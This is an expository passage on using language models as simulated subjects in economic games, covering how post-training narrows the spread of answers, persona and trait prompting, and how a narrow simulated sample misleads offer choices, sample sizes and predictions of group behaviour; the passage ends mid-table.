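An experiment could give the same dictator or public goods instructions to a base model and its tuned version, then compare both sets of answers with the full human distribution. Searches of work published since 2025 found no such test, though one may exist. *BehaviorBench* (2026) already measures models' Wasserstein distance from human choices in both games, which provides much of the method the experiment would need.

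*Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing base and tuned models against human choices. It compares three stages of seven open model families: the base model, the model after supervised fine-tuning, and the model after further training on preferences or other rewards. Copies of the same model played each other for 200 rounds in public goods games, a donation game and five other games. In the donation game, three players each decide whether to give up some of their own payoff to benefit the other two. The table gives average cooperation rates when players could see up to forty previous rounds, with ranges across four payoff settings.

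| Choice | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference or reward training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributes to the pot | 57–60% | 34–43% | 31–42% |
| Pays to benefit the others | 53–54% | 13–16% | 9–12% |

Here tuning made the models much less cooperative, whereas most chatbots share in one-off dictator games. The drop appears to come partly from how the models respond to past play. When Liu and colleagues let players see forty rounds instead of two, average cooperation over six games fell by about 1 percentage point for base models, 8 after supervised fine-tuning and 11 after the last stage of tuning. Researchers therefore can't safely treat tuning as a fixed push toward generosity that they could subtract from the results.

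The base models' rates are also hard to interpret as preferences. In the donation decisions, the models gave about 54% of the time, whether the others' total benefit was 2.4 times the cost or 1.1 times. Choosing between two labels nearly at random would produce the same pattern.

Liu and colleagues report average cooperation and don't compare the models with people, so their study can't show whether tuning moves the spread closer to the human one or further from it. In self-play, changing the model also changes its partners, so a model that defects slightly more often meets more defection, which can lower its cooperation further.

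### Which stage of training narrows the answers

The most direct evidence that tuning concentrates choices comes from a task that involves no money. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) compares 15 base models with their tuned versions on choosing one of 30 numbers. It computes the exact probability of every answer, so sampling noise doesn't affect the results. The base version of OLMo 2 7B was close to uniform, with a probability of 4.5% on its most likely number. In another pair, the base model's most likely number was 17, at 17.8%, while the tuned model chose 15 with a probability of 99.3%.

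Raters have no obvious reason to prefer 15 to 17, and with equal rewards, preference tuning would have left 17, the base model's favorite, ahead. The switch to 15 may have happened because the rewards happened to differ slightly and a weak KL penalty turned the difference into near-certainty, or because the model copied the habit from its supervised examples. Either way, a near-unanimous answer doesn't have to reflect a majority opinion or even the base model's favorite.

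Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, tried to find where in post-training Olmo 3 7B loses variety, using the checkpoints its developers published after every stage. They drew 16 answers to each prompt in 15 tasks, including summaries, math problems, stories and contested questions, and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table shows each stage's effect as a percentage of the base model's variety.

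| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Preference tuning was not the main cause of the loss of variety in Instruct or Think. DPO accounts for about a third of the total loss in Instruct and very little of it in Think, which had already lost most of its variety in supervised fine-tuning. RL-Zero skipped both stages and kept nearly all of its variety. This doesn't rule out RLHF as a cause, because most of the RL-Zero models were trained on tasks such as math and code rather than on people's preferences.

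Karouzos and colleagues suggest that the choice of training examples matters more than the name of the method. Think learned from about 2.3 million reasoning traces written by only two other models. Instruct's supervised stage started from Think's and added examples from a broader set of sources, which restored some of the lost variety. This is plausible because imitation alone should not make a majority choice more common than it is in the examples. A model that imitates examples in which 36% of dictators keep everything should learn to do so 36% of the time. If the examples come from chatbots that always share, the model will learn to always share, and the older chatbots' preference tuning may be indirectly responsible for the lost variety.

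The loss also persisted when the researchers made Think answer without reasoning first. However, variety in meaning is not the same as variety in choices. Sixteen responses that each gave $5 for a different reason would count as somewhat varied here, even though the amount given was always the same.

*SimBench* provides another comparison of stages, using OLMo 2 and human answers.

| Size | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | After DPO |
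|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 2.6 | −11.4 | −19.6 |
| 13 billion | 13.8 | −20.5 | 9.4 |
| 32 billion | 15.9 | 11.3 | 19.8 |

The drop from the first column to the second can't be attributed to fine-tuning alone, because the measurement also changed from token probabilities to written percentages. The last two columns are directly comparable, and between them DPO improved the two larger models and made the smallest one worse. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that preference tuning always harms simulation, at least when the model describes a distribution instead of sampling from it.

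Even a complete set of checkpoints can't fully separate the effects of the training stages, because each stage starts from the model the previous one produced. DPO may have had little effect on Think only because little variety remained to lose. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) addresses this by training the same models along five paths: supervised fine-tuning alone, followed by DPO, followed by reinforcement learning, or followed by both in either order. Researchers could use the same design for dictator games, with a human sample as the benchmark and several prices of giving for each simulated subject. If DPO narrowed the range of gifts on every path that included it, the evidence that preference tuning reduces variety would be much stronger than it is now.

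## Rebuilding the spread by giving models assigned types

Tuned models seem to contain more information about how people differ than their answers show, so better prompts may bring out the missing variety. Horton and colleagues tried this with three one-sentence motives, but the resulting sample had no moderate types. Jackson and colleagues replaced the motives with traits on a numerical scale, which allows for moderate types, and tested the method on 119,147 decisions by 78,657 MobLab players, a much larger set of human choices.

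### Traits on a scale from 1 to 5

Jackson and colleagues describe each simulated subject with a type vector, a list of numbers that give the strength of each trait. If the traits are altruism and risk aversion, the vector (2, 4) becomes a prompt that describes the model as a player with "Altruism: 2 out of 5" and "Risk Aversion: 4 out of 5", followed by the game's instructions. A utility function needs payoffs as inputs, but here the model translates the traits into a choice, so a researcher can use the same vector in any game that can be described in words.

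The five traits were altruism, fairness, risk aversion, strategic sophistication and trust. Each had five levels, so three traits give 125 possible types and all five give 3,125. GPT-4.1 played each type ten times in each of ten roles. Seven of the roles come from Mei and colleagues' study, which also included the prisoner's dilemma. An eighth is the beauty contest. In the other two, oil producers decide how much to pump and fishers decide how long to fish in shared waters.

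With the default prompt, GPT-4.1's choices in each role generally fell on one or two points. The default sample is clearly much narrower than the human one, but ten answers per role are too few to measure how narrow it is. A choice that the model makes in 20% of runs would have about an 11% chance of never appearing in a sample that small.

The next step is to decide how common each type should be. For each role, Jackson and colleagues looked for the weights w that minimize

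Wasserstein distance(sum over types of w × that type's choices, human choices) / range of possible choices

where no weight is negative and the weights add up to 1. Suppose that 40% of people give nothing out of $100, 20% give $20 and 40% give $50. A model told that its fairness is 1, 3 or 5 always gives $0, $30 or $50 respectively. The best weights are then 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. A fifth of the simulated gifts have to move by $10, so the distance is $2, or 2% of the range. If the default prompt always produces $50, its distance is $26, or 26% of the range.

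In the real data, risk aversion alone brought the simulated choices substantially closer to the human ones in every role. The best set of three traits was risk aversion, strategic sophistication and trust. Mixtures of types defined by these traits largely overlapped with the human distributions in most roles, and further traits added little. When the best traits were chosen separately for each role, two were often enough to bring the simulated choices as close to the full human data as a random sample of 1,000 people would be. The clearest exception was the beauty contest, although five traits still reduced the distance from the human data by 84%.

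These results show that GPT-4.1 can produce nearly the whole range of human choices, including those it rarely or never makes by default. They are weaker evidence that it can predict how common each choice is, because the weights on the 125 types are fitted to the human answers, with 124 free weights for each role. If each amount that people give is also given by at least one type, the weights can be set to match almost any histogram. Manning and Horton's agents matched the human choices in the 11–20 game perfectly in the same way, when each was told to pick a particular number.

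Jackson and colleagues also fitted the weights separately for each role, so the mix of types that matches human dictators may differ from the mix that matches human contributors to a public good. Even if each histogram is right, there may be no single mix that produces them all.

The traits' names don't reliably describe their effects. A dictator faces no risk, yet varying risk aversion improved the fit for dictators too. As one would expect, fairness improved that fit more than any other single trait, but it isn't in the set of three traits that works best across all roles. Jackson and colleagues caution that a good fit doesn't show that the model understands a trait as people do, and they don't interpret the three traits as the true dimensions of human behavior. But they find that behavior usually changes smoothly as a trait's level rises, which makes it less likely that each vector is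 just an arbitrary code for a pattern of choices.

### One type for each person

A harder test is to find a single vector that fits everything one person did. Jackson and colleagues tried this for the 1,734 people who had played at least five roles. For each person and each candidate type, they computed the average difference between the person's choice and the model's ten choices in each role, as a share of the range, then averaged this over the person's roles. They assigned each person the type with the lowest error.

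The median error was 0.288 with the default prompt and 0.132 with one trait, or about $29 and $13 in a game with a range of $100. Most of the remaining improvement came with the second and third traits, and four traits fitted slightly better than five.

People differed greatly in how well any type could fit them. The table uses an error of 0.1 as the threshold for a match.

| What it takes to match the person | People | Share |
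|---|---|---|
| Default prompt | 30 | 2% |
| One trait | 447 | 26% |
| Two to five traits | 809 | 47% |
| No type matches | 448 | 26% |

With the default prompt, GPT-4.1 evidently resembles very few people across several games. Assigning it types matches far more of them, but about a quarter still don't fit any type well, even when the researcher picks the best one after seeing all their choices. Some of these people may have preferences that GPT-4.1 can't act out from the assigned traits. Others may have chosen inconsistently, but we can't tell how many did because nobody in these data faced the same decision twice.

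The best-fitting vectors form fewer than a dozen clusters. The largest is near the middle of the scale on every trait, and another combines high risk aversion with high fairness. This resembles Bruhin and colleagues' finding that a few stable types describe most people. However, each cluster is a group of prompts that make GPT-4.1 behave like certain people, so the clusters may partly reflect which prompts GPT-4.1 responds to.

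Picking the best of many types for each person will reduce the error even if the traits are irrelevant. Jackson and colleagues showed this with five placebo traits, including a preference for the color orange, the amount of milk in one's coffee and an interest in cloud shapes. Even one placebo improved the fit substantially over the default prompt, because changing its level made the model's choices vary and gave the procedure more to choose from. Adding more placebos soon stopped improving the fit. With two or more traits, the economic ones fitted best, ahead of both the placebos and the Big Five traits from personality psychology. The content of the traits therefore matters, but part of the improvement from 0.288 to 0.132 would probably have occurred with nearly any trait that shifts the model away from its usual answer.

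### Predicting a game that was left out

Jackson and colleagues left out one role at a time to check whether the types capture something stable about a person. They chose a person's type based on at least four other roles, had the model play the left-out role as that type, and took the median of its ten answers as the prediction.

They compared the result with a machine-learning predictor that estimates a person's choice in one role from their choices in the other roles. The predictor has an advantage because it was trained on other people's choices in the role it predicts. The table gives each method's average error divided by the predictor's error, so lower is better.

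| Prediction | All ten roles | Dictator | Public goods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniformly random amount | 1.73 | 1.88 | 1.37 |
| Choice of a randomly drawn person | 1.43 | 1.29 | 1.34 |
| Strategic sophistication only | 1.24 | 1.06 | 1.14 |
| Altruism and fairness | 1.27 | 1.16 | 1.32 |
| Altruism, trust and fairness | 1.26 | 1.24 | 1.33 |
| All five traits | 1.35 | 1.25 | 1.38 |
| Best number of traits for each role | 1.11 | 1.06 | 1.14 |

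The last row is the main result, an error only 11% above the trained predictor's. But it uses the number of traits that worked best in each role, which a researcher studying a new game would not know. With one fixed set of traits for all roles, the lowest ratio is 1.24, and Jackson and colleagues also picked that set using the same results. This is still well below 1.43, so the types carry some information from one game to another.

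Adding more traits improved the fit but made the predictions worse overall. This is a typical sign of overfitting, because with thousands of types to choose from, some will match a person's four or five known choices by luck. In the public goods game, predictions using all five traits were slightly worse than predictions using a random person's choice.

It is also odd that strategic sophistication predicts gifts to a powerless recipient better than altruism and fairness do. This may be because the benchmark, a random person's choice, is easy to beat. MobLab's dictators had a median gift of $25 and a standard deviation of $21.70. The average distance from the median can never exceed the standard deviation, so predicting $25 for every dictator would be off by at most $21.70 on average. The trained predictor was off by about $19. If the dictators in this test varied about as much as the rest,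 the constant guess's error would be at most about 1.14 times the trained predictor's, which is no worse than altruism and fairness did with at least four of each person's other choices. So a trait can score well in this role simply by producing moderate gifts.

The test therefore measures how accurately a model predicts individuals, not whether it reproduces the spread. A simulated sample in which everyone gives $25 would score better than a random draw from the human population, even though the random draw has the right spread by construction. A silicon sample needs a realistic distribution even when it can't predict individuals well.

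GPT-4.1 dates from 2025, so Jackson and colleagues repeated part of the work with four newer models: GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. They varied one trait at a time and checked whether choices in each role rose or fell with its level. The newer models' patterns of effects correlated with GPT-4.1's at 0.83 to 0.88, so they can evidently act out these traits too. More altruism, for example, led to larger gifts and contributions in all the models. But the comparison doesn't include the newer models' choices under the default prompt, without assigned traits, so it can't show whether those choices are as narrowly spread as GPT-4.1's.

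### Personas without fitted weights

A researcher who has no human data for a game can't fit weights. Researchers in this position usually give the model ordinary descriptions of people, in the proportions found in a population, and hope that realistic behavior follows.

*Can Machines Think Like Humans* (Ma, 2026) tested this in the dictator game with GPT-4o and open models from four families. Each run used a random persona with nine demographic characteristics, such as age, income and occupation, and one of the 16 Myers-Briggs personality types. The sampling temperature, the stake and the relationship to the recipient also varied at random, and in some runs the dictator could take money as well as give it.

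Most models' gifts clustered at nothing and at half, which Ma contrasts with the continuous spread of human gifts. The contrast is somewhat overstated, since Engel's human dictators also had peaks at nothing and at half, so these samples look more human than a chatbot that always splits evenly. But nearly half of people give some other amount, and few of the simulated subjects do. The varied instructions may also have contributed to the two peaks. Most of the models gave more to friends than to strangers and less when they could also take money, so some selfish and generous answers may come from the same simulated person in different situations.

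Ma also checked whether 14 features of the persona and the situation changed giving in the direction that human studies report. Llama 3.1 405B matched the human findings on ten of them and GPT-4o on two. The effects often differed between models. For example, a higher household income made Gemma 2 and Llama models more generous but made Phi 3 and Qwen 2.5 less generous. Results were similar when the models were asked to predict what a person with the given profile would do instead of playing that person. Ma concludes that giving a model a human-like identity is not enough to make it behave like a person.

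Ma's results differ less from Jackson and colleagues' success than they seem to. Ma's personas changed the models' choices, as the type vectors did. But Ma drew the personas at random and used the resulting distribution, whereas Jackson and colleagues kept the types that brought the sample closer to people and gave the others little or no weight. Type vectors drawn at random would have had no particular reason to match the human distribution either.

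González Bonorino, Capra and Pantoja used much richer descriptions in *LLMs Can Model Non-WEIRD Populations*. (WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic, which describes most experimental subjects.) The researchers compiled cultural profiles of six small-scale societies, including the Hadza of Tanzania and the Machiguenga of Peru, partly from web searches. They then told GPT-3.5 to answer as a representative member of each society in the dictator game, the ultimatum game and a test of whether people value things more once they own them.

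They report that behavior varied substantially between the societies and qualitatively resembled human results where such results exist. They acknowledge that the human results may have been in the model's training data, so the resemblance doesn't show that the model could predict behavior in a society nobody has studied. They propose the method for preparing fieldwork, not replacing it.

Using one representative agent per society limits what a simulation can show about the spread of social preferences. It can capture differences between the Hadza and the Machiguenga, but it doesn't show how the Hadza differ from one another. The agent's repeated answers are again one subject answering many times. González Bonorino and colleagues found no purely self-interested behavior in any of the six societies, but this may be true of each society's typical member and still leave out a selfish minority.

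### Matching human cooperation without personas

Cera Palatsi, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues (2025) claim in *Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation across experiments* that models can match a population without personas. If they are right, the narrow range of answers in other studies may come from poor prompting, and researchers would not need to assign types.

They simulated an experiment in which more than 500 visitors to a games festival in Barcelona played one-shot games with random partners. In each game, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 10 points if both cooperate and 5 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets T points and the cooperator gets S. T ranged from 5 to 15 and S from 0 to 10, giving 121 different games. When T is above 10 and S is below 5, the game is a prisoner's dilemma.

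Llama 3.1 8B, a small tuned model, played each game 20 times. When it had to answer with a single label, its choices looked almost random. Cera Palatsi and colleagues therefore had it reason through the payoffs in set steps, and used a second model, Qwen 2.5 7B, to reject answers with errors in logic or arithmetic. Llama's cooperation rates then correlated at 0.89 with the human rates across the 121 games, compared with 0.78 for the Nash equilibrium predictions. The root-mean-square gap from the human rates was about 18 percentage points for Llama and 31 for the equilibrium.

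This is a better test of the spread than it would be in a dictator game. With only two options, the share who cooperate determines the whole distribution, so a model that matched the human rate in every game would also match the human spread. Llama doesn't quite do this. Cera Palatsi and colleagues describe its pattern as rather binary, which suggests that most of its 20 answers to a game were often the same. The correlation can still be high, as with the sharpened model in the previous section.

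Cooperation rates also can't show whether the simulated population contains types. The researchers who ran the original experiment sorted their human players into five groups:

- 20% were optimists, who cooperated when mutual cooperation paid more than T.
- 21% were pessimists, who cooperated when S was above 5, the payoff for mutual defection.
- 30% were envious and cooperated only when S was at least as large as T, so that they could not end up behind.
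- 17% were trustful and always cooperated.
- 12% followed no clear rule.

The table applies these rules to four of the games, assuming that the last group cooperates half the time.

| T | S | Who cooperates by rule | Expected cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 3 | Trustful | 23% |
| 8 | 3 | Optimists, trustful | 43% |
| 12 | 7 | Pessimists, trustful | 44% |
| 6 | 8 | All four groups | 94% |

The second and third games have almost the same cooperation rate, but different people cooperate in them. If everyone played two games like the second one, about 40% would cooperate in both, because optimists and trustful players always cooperate in such games. A model that cooperated at random 43% of the time would match each game's rate exactly, but only 18% of its simulated subjects would cooperate in both. Llama answered each game separately, so no simulated subject has a record across games that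 could reveal a type. Cera Palatsi and colleagues say that they aimed at patterns in the population, not at individuals.

The method also involves a fair amount of tuning. The researchers chose the wording of the reasoning steps and error check that produced the most cooperation in games where S is at least as large as T, since cooperating is the only sensible choice there. That standard tests for sound reasoning and doesn't use the human rates directly, although people also cooperated most in those games. A bigger problem is that the same procedure didn't work for other models. Mistral cooperated 72% of the time, compared with 48% for people, and Qwen was closer to the Nash equilibrium than to people. A researcher would have needed the human data to know that Llama was the model to trust.

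Cera Palatsi and colleagues also simulated 320 games that nobody had played and preregistered their predictions. Testing those predictions on people would provide much better evidence, because the model could not have memorized the results and the researchers could no longer adjust the prompt.

The agreement may not extend to repeated play. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) compares people with models that remember earlier rounds, over 100 rounds of play. When partners were shuffled, people cooperated 28.5% of the time on average, while several open models exceeded 80%. None of the models matched the human rate, with or without shuffling.

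### Training on human choices

Developers can also train a model further on people's choices instead of describing a type in the prompt. *A Foundation Model to Predict and Capture Human Cognition* (Marcel Binz and colleagues, 2025) presents Centaur, a language model trained this way on choices from psychology experiments. Because such training teaches a model to imitate its examples, it should in principle preserve the proportions of different choices in them. If the examples include everything that one person chose, the model could also learn which choices tend to go together, and so learn types without anyone having to name them.

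Cera Palatsi and colleagues say the realism of attempts like Centaur to model human thinking is debated, and they cite a critique titled *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*. A shortcut might work in experiments that resemble the training data, but it would be a poor basis for simulating a new one. For fairness and altruism, comparisons with human histograms like those in *BehaviorBench* could show whether a model trained this way gives nothing, half or everything as often as people do.

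Training on human choices and fitting weights to types depend on human data in the same way. The model can produce each kind of behavior on request, but the information about how common each kind is comes from people who have already played the games.

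## What goes wrong when a narrowed sample stands for a population

The effect of a narrow spread depends on how the researcher uses the simulated answers. In the first three examples below, the simulation matches the relevant human average exactly, so the errors come entirely from the missing spread.

### An offer to identical responders

The minimum that MobLab's ultimatum responders would accept averaged $35 of the $100, with a standard deviation of about $20. Suppose a simulator gives every responder a minimum of exactly $35. A proposer who relies on it will offer $35 and expect to keep $65 every time.

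If the human minimums roughly follow a normal distribution, half of them are above $35, so about half of real responders will refuse. The proposer's expected payoff from offering x is

(100 − x) × share of responders whose minimum is x or less

| Offer | Real responders who accept | Real expected payoff | Payoff the simulator predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| $35 | 50% | $32.50 | $65 |
| $40 | 60% | $35.90 | $60 |
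| $50 | 77% | $38.70 | $50 |
| $60 | 89% | $35.80 | $40 |

The proposer's best offer is close to $50. Offering $35 instead costs the proposer about $6, and the simulator's forecast of $65 is twice what the proposer will earn on average. The responders lose far more, with their average earnings falling from $38.70 to $17.50, because half of them reject the offer and get nothing.

Adding a little variation to the simulated responders improves the recommended offer more than the predicted payoff. If their minimum acceptable offers have a standard deviation of $5, the best offer appears to be $44, with an expected payoff of $54. Against real responders, that offer earns $37.70, which is within a dollar of the best possible payoff but about $16 below the prediction.

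Real minimums don't follow a normal curve very closely. Mei and colleagues calculated that always offering half would earn $45.98 against MobLab's responders, so about 92% of them would accept $50, not the 77% that the normal approximation gives. The approximation therefore understates how much an equal offer earns, probably because many people set their minimum at exactly half.

Other payoffs are less sensitive to the spread. In *Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy*, Feng, Choudhary and Shrestha (2025) had people and three models set a reserve price, the lowest price at which they would sell, in 60 rounds of an auction. The standard deviation of reserve prices was 23 for people and 8 to 12 for the models, but average profits per round were similar, at 32.8 for people and 33.0 to 34.5 for the models. The winner in this auction pays the second-highest bid or the reserve price, whichever is higher,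 so the bids often determine the price. A researcher who checked only profits would have concluded that the simulation worked, and missed both the models' narrower spread and their lower average reserve prices.

### A study with too few participants

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a new wording raises dictators' gifts by 5 points out of 100. The study should have 80% power, meaning that if the effect is real, there is an 80% chance of a statistically significant result at the 5% level. The usual approximation for the number of people in each of the two groups is

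n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation / difference)²

With the human standard deviation of 21.7, the study needs 296 people per group. If the simulated gifts have a standard deviation of 5, the formula gives 16.

With 16 people per group, the real study would have a power of about 10%. A difference would have to reach about 15 points to be significant, so any significant result would overstate the true effect at least threefold. About one in 22 of the significant results would point in the wrong direction. The researcher would most likely find no significant difference and drop a wording that works.

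A narrow spread also makes effects look larger on standardized scales, which divide a difference by the standard deviation. The same 5-point difference is 0.23 standard deviations among people and 1.0 in the simulation. This might partly explain why effect sizes were about two to three times the human ones in *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?* (2024), which repeated 156 published experiments with GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek v3. The models reproduced 73–81% of the main effects but only 46–63% of the interactions, which are effects whose size depends on something else, such as when a message changes what selfish people do but not what generous people do.

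The simulated raw differences may also be too large. If a simulation predicts a difference of 10 points when the true one is 5, the researcher will recruit 74 people per group even with the correct standard deviation, and the study will have about 29% power. The two errors multiply, so a simulation that halves the spread and doubles the difference will lead to a sample one-sixteenth the necessary size.

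### A group without free riders

Interaction can turn a small difference between samples into a large one. In the public goods game from section 1, a group of four might include one free rider and three conditional cooperators. Each conditional cooperator contributes 10 tokens in the first round and, in each later round, matches the average that the other three players gave in the previous round. The group's average contribution in the first round is 7.5 tokens.

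Now compare a simulated group of four identical players. Each contributes 7.5 tokens in the first round and then follows the same matching rule.

| Average contribution | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 5 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One free rider, three conditional cooperators | 7.5 | 5.0 | 3.3 | 1.5 | 0.2 |
| Four identical players | 7.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 |

In the mixed group, each conditional cooperator sees two others like themselves and one who contributes nothing, so their contribution falls by a third every round. In the identical group, contributions stay the same. Over ten rounds, members of the mixed group earn about 213 tokens on average and members of the identical group earn 245, although both groups began with the same average contribution.

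Contributions can decline even in a simulation that lacks the right types. Most of the conditional cooperators in Fischbacher and colleagues' study gave slightly less than the others did. If the four identical players each contribute 90% of what the others gave, their average falls to 2.9 tokens by round 10, close to the 3 tokens that Teo's human players were contributing at that point.

The two explanations lead to different advice. Suppose four of an organizer's 16 people are free riders. If the organizer put them in a group of their own, the twelve conditional cooperators would keep contributing 10 tokens each, and the average over all 16 people in round 10 would be 7.5 tokens instead of 0.2. A simulation with identical players would show no benefit from sorting, because every possible group is the same, so an organizer who relied on it would reject the measure that works best.

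These rules are simpler than real behavior, since people also learn, make mistakes and try to influence one another. But they show that matching a group's first-round average is weak evidence that a simulation can predict what the group will do next.

### Minorities that disappear

Suppose a firm considers a rule that lets any employee give up $5 of their own bonus to cut a better-paid colleague's bonus by $10. The "behindness averse" tenth of Bruhin and colleagues' students would pay up to 78 cents for each dollar cut, or $7.80 in total, while the altruistic majority would not pay for the cut at any price. A firm that sampled only typical subjects would therefore predict that nobody will use the rule.

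If one employee in ten is behindness averse, a person with nine lower-paid colleagues has a 61% chance that at least one of them will use the rule. This assumes that preferences from a student laboratory carry over to an office, which they may not. If every run of the simulation produces the same cooperative employee, the rule will look safe no matter how many runs are added, because the sample lacks the people who would abuse it.

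A selfish minority creates the same problem for any policy that relies on restraint, such as an honesty box or a shared budget that any member can empty. The most selfish person may determine whether such a policy can continue, even though its usual cost depends on how the average person behaves.

Getting the demographics right does not solve this, because every demographic group contains selfish and generous people. Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position: LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* that a simulation can include an underrepresented group and still portray it as a homogeneous stereotype. The simulated subjects then vary very little within each group, though the groups differ widely from one another. Such a sample could have the correct numbers of women, retirees and rural residents and still include no one who would refuse to share.

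### The case for using simulated subjects anyway

The best evidence for simulated subjects comes from experiments that aim only to estimate an average effect, as many do. In *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments* (*Nature*, 2026), Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues assembled 70 preregistered survey experiments with nationally representative American samples, covering 119,330 participants and 469 experimental effects. They gave GPT-4 the experimental materials and profiles of fictional participants. The profiles included age, education, ethnicity, gender, party and ideology, according to *Der berechenbare Mensch*, a report in the German newspaper taz. The researchers then compared the simulated answers between conditions, just as they would with people.

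The predicted effects correlated strongly with the real ones and were about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of human judges. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, an earlier working paper by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, reported a correlation of 0.85 on a slightly different version of the archive. Accuracy remained high for studies that had not been published or posted before GPT-4's training data ended, so the model was not just recalling results.

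GPT-4 overestimated the effects, by a factor of about two according to Bickley, an economist who wrote a commentary on the study. If that factor is consistent, halving the predictions easily corrects it, and taz reports that human forecasters overestimated the effects too. Bickley adds that combining the model's predictions with human forecasts was more accurate than using either alone. Without a simulated pilot, researchers would often have to guess, and the model does well by comparison.

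Pilots can also be useful when their predictions contain a good deal of error. Suppose a researcher has 20 candidate treatments and can test only one on people. If predicted and real effects follow a joint normal distribution with a correlation of 0.85, the treatment with the highest prediction will on average be about 1.6 standard deviations better than one picked at random. With a correlation of 0.4, the advantage is still 0.75 standard deviations. The savings can be large, too. Nautilus' *Why Are We Using Machines to Study Our Inner Lives?* mentions a study in which exploratory work with simulated participants cost $2,125, compared with an estimated $375,000 for human ones.

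Drawing on results like these, Anthis and colleagues regard the lack of diversity as one of five solvable problems, along with bias, excessive agreeableness, human-like answers produced by non-human mechanisms, and poor generalization to new settings. To increase diversity, they suggest richer prompts, steering a model's activations, and training on social science data. In one project they cite, the prompts included long interviews with 1,052 Americans. The simulations predicted the interviewees' survey answers 85% as accurately as the interviewees' own answers from two weeks earlier did. Until researchers solve these problems, Anthis and colleagues recommend cautious use in pilots and exploratory studies, where finding an interesting possibility can matter more than avoiding a false lead.

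*Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, by Kolluri, Wu and colleagues, provides some evidence of progress. They trained models on 2.9 million individual answers from 210 experiments, and the best model's predictions for studies left out of training were 36% closer to the human distributions. But Gupta (2026), in *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research*, reports a study in which digital twins, simulations modeled on particular people, did not reproduce those people's views. This is stronger evidence against simulating a known person than against simulating a population.

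### When narrowing distorts the average effect

An average treatment effect is the difference between two averages, so in principle predicting it doesn't require a realistic spread of answers. If every simulated subject gave the human average for their condition, the predicted effect would be perfect. But preference tuning usually narrows answers by exaggerating whichever one is already more common, rather than by moving them all to the average.

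A treatment that raises the share of people who split equally by 10 percentage points can have very different simulated effects, depending on how large that share is without the treatment. This follows from the formula in section 6 with κ = 0.1 and even starting odds, assuming that the raters' preferences match what people do.

| Real share who split equally | Real effect | Simulated share | Simulated effect |
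|---|---|---|---|
| From 45% to 55% | +10 points | From 12% to 88% | +76 points |
| From 60% to 70% | +10 points | From 98% to over 99.9% | +2 points |

Halving these predictions would not correct either of them. Varied profiles, unlike one repeated prompt, could make the jump more gradual by averaging over simulated people who switch at different points. This may be part of why Ashokkumar and colleagues' method worked so well.

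Gao, Burtch and colleagues (2024), in *Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates*, found errors of this kind in the 11–20 money request game, described in section 2. They ran eight models 1,000 times each and compared their requests with those of the original human players. The most advanced models nearly always requested 19 or 20, while people most often requested 17. GPT-3.5's requests varied more than people's, so they didn't match the human distribution either.

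Someone who thought human opponents would request 19 shekels would request 18 and expect to receive 38, including the bonus of 20. Only 12% of the human players requested 19, so requesting 18 would earn 18 + 20 × 0.12 = 20.4 shekels on average. Requesting 17 would earn an average of 23, because 30% of the players requested 18.

Gao and colleagues also tested two variants of the game, which serve as treatments. The first lets a player who requests 20 win the bonus if the other player requests 11. People chose 19 more often in this variant, but the choices of GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus did not change at all. The second sets a fixed cost for requesting less than 20. People's choices barely changed, while those of GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Sonnet shifted markedly. A researcher who piloted the experiment on these models would have missed a real effect in the first variant and expected a nonexistent one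 in the second.

If a simulated pilot suggests an effect that does not exist, the human experiment will expose the mistake, which is why pilots can tolerate some errors. But if the pilot misses a real effect, researchers may never run the human experiment. A treatment that works mainly on selfish people, for example, will seem useless in a simulated sample that has none. This strengthens a worry in the Nautilus article that simulated pilots will steer research toward questions that models can already predict.

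Changing the prompts and adding examples mostly failed to fix the problem. Assigning a role or changing the language altered some models' choices even though the rules stayed the same. Giving models examples of human answers brought them slightly closer to people, but only a fine-tuned version of GPT-4o matched the human distribution, and Gao and colleagues believe that it merely copied the published data. They also found that the models could recite the instructions of classic games perfectly but not those of this one, so some earlier successes in classic games may partly reflect memorization.

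One game cannot show how often such failures occur, and the models were from early 2024. Manning and Horton's fitted mixture of personas later came much closer to human choices. Ashokkumar and colleagues' archive provides much better evidence of how often predictions succeed, but it consists of American survey experiments. In their secondary archive of 15 megastudies, with 606 effects, the correlations were lower, though comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts. Neither study shows how well a model predicts a treatment's effect on the distribution of gifts in a dictator game.

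### Matching the check to the use

The average is enough when the quantity of interest is proportional to each person's choice. If 1,000 people give to a charity, the total is 1,000 times the average gift, no matter who gave what. A proposer's payoff works differently, because it jumps from nothing to $65 when a responder's minimum falls from $36 to $35. In general, for a quantity f that depends on one person's choice,

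average of f(choice) = f(average choice)

holds for every population only if f is a straight line. Sample sizes depend on squared deviations, so they need the variance. What happens in a group depends on which people meet and how each of them responds over time, so it needs types as well as a distribution for each decision.

Some of these quantities are averages of something other than the choice itself. For example, the share of responders who accept $35 is the average of a variable that is 1 for people who accept and 0 for everyone else. A researcher choosing an offer should therefore compare the model with people on that share, because a model can match people's average minimum acceptable offer and still get the share wrong. The table applies this reasoning to the main uses.

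| Use | What it depends on | What to check against people |
|---|---|---|
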